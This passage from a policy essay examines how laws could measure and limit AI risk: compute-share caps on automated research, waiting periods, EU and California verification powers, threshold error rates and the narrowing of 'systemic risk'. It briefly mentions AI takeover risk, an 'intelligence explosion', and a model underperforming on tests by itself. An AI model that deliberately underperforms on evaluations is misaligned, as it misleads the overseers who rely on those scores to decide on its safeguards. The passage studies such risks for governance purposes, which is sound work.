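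This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that avoiding numbers avoids the judgement, but a weaker answer to the complaint about precision. A company can find a model's risk tolerable and release it without being able to tell 0.01 from 0.0001. Koessler and colleagues concede that estimates are too unreliable to decide the matter alone, and would use them as one consideration among several. Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a "toy model", though they think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

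A legislature could use the estimates without setting a score that developers must meet. It could require developers to state their tolerance before testing, give a range for each input, and identify the input that would most easily reverse their decision. In the earlier calculation, a developer might report a pass rate of 0.1 to 10 percent. If a red team later got through in 30 percent of its campaigns, the regulator would know which part of the argument had failed and could require the developer to redo it.

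## Measuring automated AI research for legal limits

Redoing a safety argument can take months, and a developer whose AI systems do much of its research may have a new model by then. Lawmakers have started to propose limits on "recursive self-improvement" (RSI), a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. California's November 2026 recommendations would let the state cap the development and use of RSI. To enforce a cap, the state would have to measure how much RSI is happening.

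### What the proposals define

The Governor of California's announcement describes RSI as a scenario in which a model "can design its own successor without human input". Read literally, this excludes any company where a person approves the plan for the next model, even if that person changes nothing. The definition is also all-or-nothing, so it provides no quantity to cap. To stop a company before full RSI, the state would have to cap something that comes earlier, such as the share of research that AI does.

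Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a similar definition: an AI system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously. It adds, "We are not there yet". The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* instead uses the term for the point when AI fully automates AI research and development. Suppose a model trains a slightly larger version of itself from a known recipe, with no help, while people still do all the research on new methods. California's definition would probably apply and Carnegie's would not.

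Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist, as Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. A criminal ban needs an especially clear definition of what it covers, because almost every large developer already uses AI to help build AI. The SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft that Hashim and colleagues describe, would instead let the federal government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

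A growth limit avoids the question of who did the research, but it needs a scale of capability and a period over which to measure the change. A regulator could use the AI Security Institute's measure of the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, and allow that length to double at most once every eight months instead of every 4.7 months. This limit would cover only hacking, and a developer would learn that it had exceeded the limit only after training the model.

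The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, wrote in June that metrics for recursive self-improvement did not yet exist. Companies have since published several figures on how much of their work AI does, but these figures measure different things.

### What the companies' figures count

Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). This figure measures who wrote the code and gives little information about who decided what to write. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of typing the code themselves.

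Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Measuring who leads the work comes closer to what lawmakers worry about, but Claude led under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. A different definition of "led" could change the figure substantially.

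Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Yet AI wrote most of the company's production code.

One company could truthfully report all three figures. Suppose its staff and AI systems make 1,000 code changes in a month. AI writes 910 of them, and people steer or contribute to 880. The company also runs 100 research projects, and AI leads 26. Its "AI share" is 91 percent if it counts code changes written by AI, 12 percent if it counts only changes made without human involvement, and 26 percent if it counts projects led by AI.

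None of these figures shows how much faster research has become. DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress. Anthropic's August risk report described internal research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). One likely reason, according to The Decoder, is that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If writing code takes 40 percent of a project's time and AI cuts that to nothing, the project still takes 60 percent as long, so it goes only about 1.7 times as fast.

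No figure fits California's definition. DeepMind's 12 percent comes closest to "without human input", but it covers code changes, which are a tiny part of designing a model. Anthropic's 26 percent covers research more broadly but includes supervised work. Even a very high share of unaided work would not establish recursive self-improvement (RSI). If building a successor takes 200 decisions and AI has a 99 percent chance of getting each one right without help, it has only a 13 percent chance of getting all 200 right.

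The most direct test would be to give a model some computing power and see whether it can produce a better model without human help. A small version of this test would be informative, but a full-scale one would be what the state wants to prevent. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute because, according to Anthropic, they can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and the evidence for that has to come from inside the companies. For now, the 26 percent figure is probably the most useful early warning, if outsiders can check the ratings and every company uses the same definition.

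### Limiting the share of computing power

Regulators could instead limit the resources that AI research uses. Many people want to "pace" AI development, but *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that no one knows what that means or how to do it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) offers one of the most concrete answers so far. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, then reduce the share they use to make models more capable.

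The company first logs every job on its chips. For a research job, the log records who owns it, the type of chip, the time it ran, the code and data, and which AI agent started it. For a job that runs a finished model, the log records whether the output feeds into training. The company then uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else.

It also has to convert different chips into one unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. Suppose a company uses 1,000 new chips for capabilities research and 2,500 H100s to serve customers. If a new chip counts as 2.5 H100s, capabilities research takes half the total. If it counts as four, perhaps because it is better at some kinds of work, the share is 62 percent. Dean and Larsen would therefore have companies publish their conversion ratios along with the totals, for example every two weeks, and have an outside auditor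 check the result.

The examples show the same kind of company before and after it shifts its computing power. The figures are illustrative, not measured at a real laboratory.

| Use of computing power | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Software that screens for misuse | 4% | 11% |
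| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the capabilities total, which falls from 66 to 20 percent. On the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway form of RSI, by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use the year to agree on something more durable. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

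If a law caps the share of a company's computing power used for automated AI research, the amount used can still grow with the company's total. If that total grows 3.3-fold, 20 percent of the new total equals 66 percent of the old one. More efficient methods weaken the cap further. If efficiency triples in a year, as in the earlier examples on training compute, 15 percent of the same total produces as much research as 45 percent did before. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, or cap the amount of computing power instead and adjust that limit for efficiency.

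Dean and Larsen argue that the error could be as low as about 6 percent, even if companies try hard to mislead the auditors. Nobody has built the system they describe, and their estimate assumes auditing measures beyond the basic version, which they consider too weak to verify a slowdown. How much the error matters also depends on what it is a percentage of. If a company reports 15 percent, the true share could be 21 percent if the error is 6 percent of all the company's computing power, but at most about 16 percent if it is 6 percent of the reported figure.

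A version of this idea appears in SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which California State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December. Large developers would publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide computing power among risk mitigation, research and customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The bill would cover the five fastest-moving laboratories, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps on computing power every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

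Data Governance Signal describes the capped activity as building more capable systems, while Focal News describes it as recursive self-improvement (RSI). Under California's definition of RSI, a company whose staff still direct the research could use all its computing power on new models and report none of it as RSI. A workable cap has to cover capabilities research whether people or AI systems direct it.

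### Three borderline projects

Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They acknowledge that the category is hard to define precisely, but think the exact wording matters little as long as work outside it can't produce large capability gains.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, set three tests for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress, the definition should still work when companies reframe what they do, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. A definition that counted everything an AI company does would pass all three, but Westover and Sheffield leave out narrow safety work and narrow product development so that companies can use the remaining computing power to improve safety and serve the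 public. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.

Suppose a company under a 15 percent cap spends 12 percent of its computing power on obvious capabilities research and 2 percent on each of three other projects.

- **A cheating detector.** A safety team trains software to spot when a coding model fakes its test results. The company also uses the detector to remove bad examples from its training data, which makes the next model better at coding.
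- **A refunds assistant.** A product team adapts an existing model to follow one airline's refund rules.
- **A hacking evaluation.** Testers run a new model through thousands of simulated attacks to see whether it has crossed a capability threshold.

The detector counts under Dean and Larsen's definition because it improves both safety and capabilities. It would be easier to exclude if it only watched for cheating while the model is in use. The refunds assistant looks like narrow product development, so Westover and Sheffield would probably exclude it. A literal reading of "any positive capabilities effects" might include it, since the model gets better at something, but counting it would do little to slow AI progress. If the team found a general way to make models follow long instructions, the project would count as capabilities research.

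How to classify the hacking evaluation depends on how the company uses the results. If it uses them only to decide on safeguards, the work is safety testing. But records of successful attempts are also useful training material, and the company might decide to train on them months later. It would then need to correct the log and any report it had already published on the work.

The company complies if only the detector counts, which makes the total 14 percent, but not if all three count, which makes it 18 percent. Reviewers could reach either result even if no one hid any jobs, so a regulator would need to publish worked examples like these and update them as disputes arise.

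### Objections to a compute-share limit

Dean and Larsen acknowledge that companies might relabel capabilities research as something else, and could drift towards favourable labels without deliberate deception. They propose that each company state explicitly that it is not misclassifying work, ideally in a document that carries legal liability. Each company would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the computing power used outside that category is mislabelled, a sample of 30 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only a fiftieth is mislabelled, the chance is 45 percent. Even when the sample includes a mislabelled project, someone would still have to recognise the problem from the description.

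Dual-purpose research is harder to classify. Counting it as capabilities work closes an obvious loophole, but it also makes useful safety projects compete with ordinary research for space under the cap. A company might drop the cheating detector first because it earns less than a better coding model. Westover and Sheffield accept such drawbacks to keep the definition robust.

An economic model gives some reason to consider a minimum for safety research as well. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking computing power for safety research from customers with taking it from capabilities research. In one scenario, taking it from customers early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, which is within one percentage point of the result under the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. These probabilities follow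 from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan also finds that committing to fixed shares before anyone knows how well safety research works makes outcomes only slightly worse, except when the safety work also advances capabilities, and such projects are the hardest to classify.

Some gains need little computing power. A researcher might find a better training method with a few small experiments that use very little of the cap. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little computing power as negligible. That is reasonable if important discoveries usually need large experiments, but much less so if AI systems get good at choosing which small ones to run. However, the AI systems' own work also uses computing power, which Dean and Larsen count when the work serves capabilities research.

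Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, gives a reason to limit experiments even though some discoveries will get through. If a law delays only large training runs, researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay. Capabilities may then jump when the runs resume, because a company can use all those improvements at once.

The simplest alternative, suggested in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, would be to require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models during a temporary pause. This would remove most of the classification, because officials would no longer have to separate safety research from capabilities research. However, companies would have to stop both.

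### Waiting periods

A law could also make a company wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic, which he runs, has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) notes that SB 27 also includes a delay.

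Suppose building the next model takes 100 days with the old model's help. The company can keep working with the old model during the wait, then switch to the new one. The table shows the total time, in days, if using the new model from the start would have cut the job to 80 days or to 20.

| Time with the new model from the start | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 83 | 92 | 98 |
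| 20 | 31 | 68 | 92 |

A waiting period holds a company back only a little while AI gives modest help with research, but much more if AI starts to speed up research dramatically. The restriction therefore tightens without anyone having to measure recursive self-improvement or revise a cap. However, it doesn't slow the work people do themselves, and the law would have to define a "new" model, since companies update their models continually.

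Officials could read a calendar more easily than a log of computing jobs, but they would still need the log. Lifland points out that they would have to check that no internal job was using the restricted model, distinguish internal jobs from customers' jobs, and make sure the company had disclosed all its computing power.

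## Verifying compliance and detecting avoidance

A regulator has to get a company's log of computing jobs, and most of the other figures in these laws, from the company itself. Verification therefore largely means comparing a developer's account with evidence the developer doesn't control. Every way of doing this still requires the regulator to take something on trust.

| Method | What it can confirm | What it takes on trust |
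|---|---|---|
| Notification by the developer | The figure the developer stands behind, and its method | The inputs, and that silent developers are below the threshold |
| Documents on request | Whether the figure fits other records, such as energy use | That the records are complete |
| Outside estimate | A model's rough size | Company announcements and guesses about efficiency |
| Cloud and chip records | The most computing a customer could have done | That no other supplier was involved |
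| Official testing | What the model did under test | That the model performed as well as it could |
| Independent audit | Whether the company's controls exist and meet the auditor's criteria | The auditor's independence, and the records the company chose to show |

### Notifications and records

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a provider should estimate a model's training compute before the main run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 operations, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider reports the total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describes its estimation method. The guidelines permit an error of 30 percent, so the true total in that example could be between 1.6 × 10^25 and 3.0 × 10^25.

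The Commission can check the provider's multiplication and notice if a stage of training is missing, but it can't tell from the notification whether the number of tokens is correct. It also receives no notification from a provider whose estimate is 9.5 × 10^24, even if the provider left out half its operations to reach that figure. If the Commission discovers a model that should have been notified, it can designate the model and fine the provider, and the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. A provider that contests its classification must still meet the duties while the Commission considers its arguments.

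Providers below the threshold still have to keep technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request. According to the European Commission, this includes the computing resources and energy used, although some open-source models are exempt. The office can use the energy figure as a rough check on the reported computation. The earlier run of 3.8 × 10^25 operations used 16,000 chips for 69 days. If each chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the run uses about 37 gigawatt-hours, or roughly one gigawatt-hour for every 10^24 operations. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations and 30 gigawatt-hours on similar chips would need to explain the extra energy, which may have an innocent cause, such as a series of failed experiments.

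The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 52*). Rivals and researchers can then point out models missing from the list.

### Estimates from outside

If a developer publishes neither a model's size nor its number of training tokens, outsiders have to estimate its training compute from news about data centres and release dates. Suppose they conclude that the developer used 12,000 to 24,000 H100 chips for 50 to 100 days, at 25 to 50 percent of peak speed. Each range spans only a factor of two, but together they put training compute between 1.3 × 10^25 and 1.03 × 10^26 operations. That is enough to conclude that the model exceeds the EU threshold, but not to determine whether it exceeds California's.

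Cloud companies have better records. A customer that rents 5 million H100-hours can't have done more than 1.8 × 10^25 operations at the chip's 16-bit peak speed, or about 3.6 × 10^25 with 8-bit arithmetic. An invoice can therefore rule out a run above 10^26 operations on the rented chips. It is weaker evidence that a run exceeded a threshold, because it doesn't show whether the customer was training a model or serving users. A developer that rents from several companies, or owns chips, could have done much more computing than one supplier's records show.

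### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require answers to its questions and penalize false ones. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may test a model either to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks if the model is already in the systemic-risk category.

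Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), testers' access may include the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, up to everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. Otherwise, the developer could see the test questions and train its next model on them. The Commission can also appoint outside experts, but it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

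These powers are better suited to checking a model's capabilities than its training compute. With the weights, testers can run the model and count its parameters, but they still need the training records to find out how many tokens the developer trained it on.

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can be fined for intentionally or negligently supplying misleading information or refusing access. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Deterrence depends heavily on detection, because if the company has only a 5 percent chance of getting caught, its expected EU fine is at most €30 million.

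The first cases concern the summer's breaches by models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that in early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and that formal investigations might open that month or in January. It is too early to know how well the testing powers work. The office also has limited staff to use them. Only 40 of its 140 employees work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

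### California's private auditors

California is relying more on private auditors. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, on "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors.

*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to write, by January 2028, the criteria for designating auditors with expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organizations. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. An earlier version, analysed by a State Assembly committee, would have had a state commission publish standards for the audits. Without common standards, two organisations could test the same model and disagree, and a developer could hire the more lenient one.

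The company under assessment may pay the organisation at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an auditor that wants its contract renewed still has a reason to be lenient. Each organisation must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding, but the law doesn't require these reports to include results for any particular model.

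Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. A developer that hires one may benefit in court, where an audit is relevant to a claim that its model caused harm but doesn't settle the claim. The recommendations the Governor of California announced in November would make independent testing compulsory.

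AB 1405 covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From January 2029, only registered auditors may offer these audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must sign a statement that they followed the law's rules, and they may not take or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from such jobs for 12 months afterwards. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry. The registry should make it easier to catch a dishonest auditor, but registration isn't evidence that an auditor can recognise a dangerous model.

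### Scoring a rule by its mistakes

These methods check whether a model meets a criterion, but a regulator also needs to know whether the criterion picks out the right models. It can score a legal rule the way engineers score a spam filter, by counting both the dangerous models the rule misses and the harmless ones it flags. For example, if 10 out of 200 models are dangerous and a compute threshold flags 30, at least 20 of the flagged models are harmless.

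| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 | 23 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 167 | 170 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The rule misses 3 dangerous models and needlessly burdens 23 others. Its recall, the share of dangerous models it catches, is 70 percent. Its precision, the share of flagged models that are dangerous, is 23 percent. Its accuracy, the share of all models it classifies correctly, is 87 percent, but that number is misleading because a rule that flagged nothing would score 95 percent.

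Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other.

| Threshold | Flagged | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Burdened needlessly | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 12 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 50% | 42% |
| Original | 30 | 7 | 3 | 23 | 70% | 23% |
| Lower | 60 | 9 | 1 | 51 | 90% | 15% |

Replacing the original threshold with the lower one catches 2 more dangerous models and burdens 28 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is more than 14 times as bad as burdening a harmless one. Each extra dangerous model caught costs the developers of harmless models $280,000 if the burden is a notice that costs $20,000 to prepare, or $70 million if it is a $5 million audit.

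A second test can improve the tradeoff between catching dangerous models and burdening harmless ones. Suppose all 60 models above the lower threshold take a capability test that catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones. About 13 models would then face the full duties, about 8 of them dangerous. The combined rule catches more dangerous models than the original threshold and imposes the full duties on about 5 harmless models instead of 23, though all 60 have to take the test.

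In practice nobody has the list of 10 dangerous models. A regulator can estimate precision by examining the models it flagged, but to estimate recall it must also test models it didn't flag. A random sample of 20 of the 170 unflagged models would have only a 31 percent chance of including at least one of the 3 dangerous ones. Testing half of them would raise the chance to 88 percent. The EU's powers aren't well suited to random checks, because one ground for testing covers only models already in the systemic-risk category and the other applies only after the office finds that it has insufficient information.

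### When developers respond to the measure

The scores also hold only if developers don't react to the rule. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop measuring well once people use it as a target. Compute tracked capability while developers had no legal reason to build capable models with less of it. Suppose that, after the law passes, developers replace 4 of the 7 dangerous models that the rule flags with equally dangerous ones below the threshold. The rule then flags 26 models, of which 3 are dangerous, so its recall falls from 70 to 30 percent and its precision from 23 to 12 percent.

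Avoidance is a problem when the measured quantity falls and the danger doesn't. One sign is a cluster of models just below a threshold, as has happened with banks. For AI, such clustering is still a prediction. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations, but better training methods would explain that as well as avoidance would. Even if 8 of the 10 models nearest a threshold were below it, chance alone would put at least that many below about one time in 18. EU notifications wouldn't reveal the pattern because they cover only models above the threshold. The AI Office would have to request documents from developers of models below it.

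Another sign of avoidance is a change in accounting that lowers the reported total while chip use, energy and training data stay the same. An overseer can ask for the totals of the old and new models under both the old and new accounting methods. Suppose a developer reported 1.2 × 10^25 operations for its last model and reports 9 × 10^24 for the new one. If the old method gives 1.3 × 10^25 for the new model, the change in method explains the whole drop, though the new method may still be better. No clear public example yet supports the prediction that developers will use their freedom in counting to escape a law.

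The evidence on test results is stronger, but most of it concerns scores that are too high, such as GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on an older hacking test. Developers want high scores for advertising, but a legal capability threshold gives them a reason to want low ones. The claim that they will deliberately test their models badly is only a prediction. A model may also underperform on its own, as Astra can.

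A developer's low score is a sign of possible avoidance if outsiders can't reproduce it. Weak prompting or a small budget could also explain the gap, so an overseer should ask for the prompts, tools and spending limits behind the original result. The Commission's testers can then repeat the evaluation with the developer's logging switched off. If they get 60 percent where the developer reported 30 percent, the developer must explain the difference or risk a fine for misleading information.

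## What the measurable version leaves out

Even an honest, repeatable score covers only the dangers that someone chose to test for. In the EU, that choice starts with the term "systemic risk", which legislators, the drafters of the code of practice and the companies each narrow before anyone writes a test.

### From the statute to the test

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through either a model's reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on a model.

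The legislature had a wide range of harms in mind. The list on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page includes biological weapons and hacking, but also discrimination, disinformation, loss of privacy, and a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting an entire city.

The code of practice, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, starts out almost as broad. Its examples include risks to privacy, non-discrimination, the environment and animal welfare. But signatories only have to consider these when they search for risks their model might pose. The four risks they must always assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. A company can consider discrimination and then drop it if it decides the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

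| Step | Who decides | What remains | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recital 110 | EU legislature | A long, open-ended list of harms | Nothing expressly |
| Article 3(65) | EU legislature | Risks specific to high-impact capabilities | Harms that ordinary models cause just as much |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, after consulting companies and others | Four compulsory risks | Discrimination, privacy and the environment, unless a company's own search identifies them |
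| Capability levels | Each company | At OpenAI, levels for three of the four | Manipulation |
| Test | The company or an outside tester | One model's score on set tasks | Most harm that comes from many systems or many users together |

OpenAI sets no levels for manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with the code. Manipulation is one of the four compulsory risks, and the code lets a company use other criteria instead of tiers only for risks outside those four. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the code, is written for a developer concerned with "potential catastrophic risks". A company that copied it would start from a narrower aim than the Act's.

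The recital mentions interaction among AI systems, and the code covers it only in part. The code lists collusion and poor coordination between models as possible sources of risk but makes neither a compulsory risk in its own right.

Failures caused by wide adoption are even harder to see in a test of one model. Suppose five employers each use different hiring software, and each program wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, only one qualified applicant in 100,000 is rejected by all five. If the employers all use the same model and it judges each applicant the same way every time, one in ten is rejected by all five. Each model's error rate is 10 percent in both cases, so testing one model's accuracy would not reveal the difference.

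One explanation for the narrowing, from Carey, is that companies will limit systemic risk to what they can quantify and model. Carey cites a draft of the code that moved fundamental rights to a list of risks for "potential consideration". But measurability can't be the whole explanation, because the compulsory list includes manipulation and leaves out discrimination, which researchers can already measure in many ways. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations that cover social bias among other things, and it describes tests for manipulation as early-stage.

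International practice doesn't explain these omissions either. The code says its list takes account of the international approaches in Recital 110, but the recital says those approaches also identified discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy. A survey of 76 experts, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), likewise included specialists in discrimination and bias. The drafters seem to have judged which harms are worst.

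### The case for a wider meaning

Hacker and colleagues start from the financial meaning of systemic risk, the breakdown of a whole system, and think a definition based on the abilities of single models misses this. They define systemic risk by the scale of the harm, whether it exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals, whether it is reversible, and whether it can cascade in ways that are hard to predict. Such harm could come from one widely used model, several models that fail in the same way, or a model built into a platform or a public institution such as a police force.

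Much of Hacker and colleagues' criticism concerns the word "specific". It could mean that only the most advanced models pose a given kind of risk, which would exclude almost every risk, since older models can also help hackers. It could also mean that the risk comes from abilities that advanced models share with other models, such as writing text, which would include almost every risk. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a reading that broad, but they conclude that the Act requires something in between, under which the risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models. Under that reading, if an old model and a new one each wrongly reject 10 applicants in 1,000, the risk is not systemic, however many people it affects, but it might be if the new model wrongly rejects 15.

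Hacker and colleagues still conclude that large-scale discrimination meets the definition. They acknowledge mixed evidence that bias gets worse in more advanced models, so they also argue that people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more. Wider use and greater trust make the harm larger, but this is mainly an argument about reach, and the definition requires a link to capabilities. False statements that a model presents as fact are even harder to fit under the definition, because better models tend to make fewer of them. Hacker and colleagues see only a "narrow road" to covering them, based on the idea that an advanced model's errors are more convincing.

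They think the EU's Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess four groups of risks:

- illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm to public health, children and people's wellbeing, and gender-based violence

The list applies to old and new technology alike, and nobody has to show an effect on the EU's market. It is clearly a better description of what people fear from AI than the code's four risks. But the Digital Services Act never defines systemic risk, and critics whom Hacker and colleagues cite say this leaves the term's meaning open to political pressure and bargaining with platforms. The law also covers an AI model only when a large platform or search engine builds the model into its service, so it would not cover the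 hiring model in the example.

When a platform uses a general-purpose model, the AI Act presumes that compliance with the platform rules is enough, unless significant risks emerge that those rules don't cover. Hacker and colleagues warn that this presumption works only if someone assesses the model and the platform together. Grok, for example, produced sexualised images that the platform X then spread, so separate assessments of the two could each have understated the harm.

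### The case for a short list

A duty to assess every effect on society would be very hard to enforce. If a company had to test for a dozen harms in each of the EU's 24 official languages, it would need 288 evaluations before releasing a model. It could do all of them badly, and an inspector would struggle to say which failure mattered. If the company has to assess only four risks, the inspector can ask for a good assessment of each.

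The experts who led the drafting of the code said they had assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, argues that frontier laws are not designed to protect privacy or civil rights, and that other laws do this by regulating how people use a system. Examples include Colorado's law on automated decisions and changes to Illinois's Human Rights Act.

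This argument is strong when applied to hiring. An employer has records of who applied and who got the job, while the model's developer may have neither. The AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk and regulates it separately. The argument is weaker for general chatbots. Carey points out that systems built on general-purpose models mostly have only transparency duties unless they fall into a high-risk category.

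Laws about use also tend to apply to each user separately. Each of the five employers could show that its software wrongly rejects only 10 percent of qualified applicants, and no one would be responsible for the people all five turned away.

Hacker and colleagues suggest a way to limit the duties without narrowing the term. The law would define systemic risk broadly, then state separately which models the heavier duties apply to and why, for example to spare small companies or to concentrate enforcement where it matters most. This would not protect anyone whom the current Act leaves unprotected, but legislators would have to say that they were leaving out some systemic risks for practical reasons, rather than treat the omitted harms as something other than systemic risk.

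### The four-fifths rule

US employment law shows what can happen when people forget why a number was chosen. A hiring practice has a "disparate impact" if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Under 1978 guidelines, federal agencies generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate as evidence of disparate impact.

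Watkins, McKenna and Chen explain in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) that regulators with limited resources used the rule outside court, and that failing it was neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. Courts gave more weight to tests of statistical significance, which can give the opposite result. Suppose a small employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women. The ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 0.6, which fails the rule, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 65 percent of the time. A large employer that hires 50 percent of 10,000 men and 45 percent of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.9 and passes, although chance almost certainly can't explain the gap.

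The statistics are also only the start of a case. The parties can dispute which population to compare the employer's choices with, and the employer can argue that its practice is necessary for the business.

In 2015 Feldman and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, turned the rule into a formula and called the result "disparate impact":

selection rate of the minority group / selection rate of the majority group ≤ 0.8

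The formula leaves out the employer's defence and changes the comparison. The guidelines compared each group with the one that had the highest rate, while the formula compares the minority with the majority. If an employer selects 40 percent of the majority and 60 percent of a minority, the formula gives 1.5, which indicates no problem, but the original rule gives 0.67 and flags the employer.

The formula's result also depends on which outcome is counted. A lender that approves 98 percent of one group and 95 percent of another has an approval ratio of 0.97, but it rejects the second group two and a half times as often as the first.

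Software toolkits then applied the threshold beyond hiring. The documentation for Aequitas, a free toolkit for checking AI models, said that any disparity between 0.8 and 1.25 "will be deemed fair", and applied this range to other measures, such as the rate of false alarms. Another toolkit, Audit-AI, called the ratio a legal requirement and used it outside employment as well. Some toolkits could also alter the data until the ratio passed.

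Watkins and colleagues count at least 600,000 downloads of such toolkits, but this figure overstates the problem. More than half were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, which deliberately suggested no threshold and warned users about moving measures from one setting to another. The downloads also don't show how many people mistook the ratio for the law. Still, leaving out a threshold doesn't always keep people from using one. Watkins and colleagues describe a data scientist who found none in Fairlearn and took the 80 percent threshold from a different toolkit.

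A training compute threshold could also leave out part of what it is meant to measure. The European Commission's FAQ says that passing 10^25 operations suggests a model could significantly affect the EU's market through its reach or its harmful effects, but a count of operations doesn't measure reach.

### Value judgements inside technical choices

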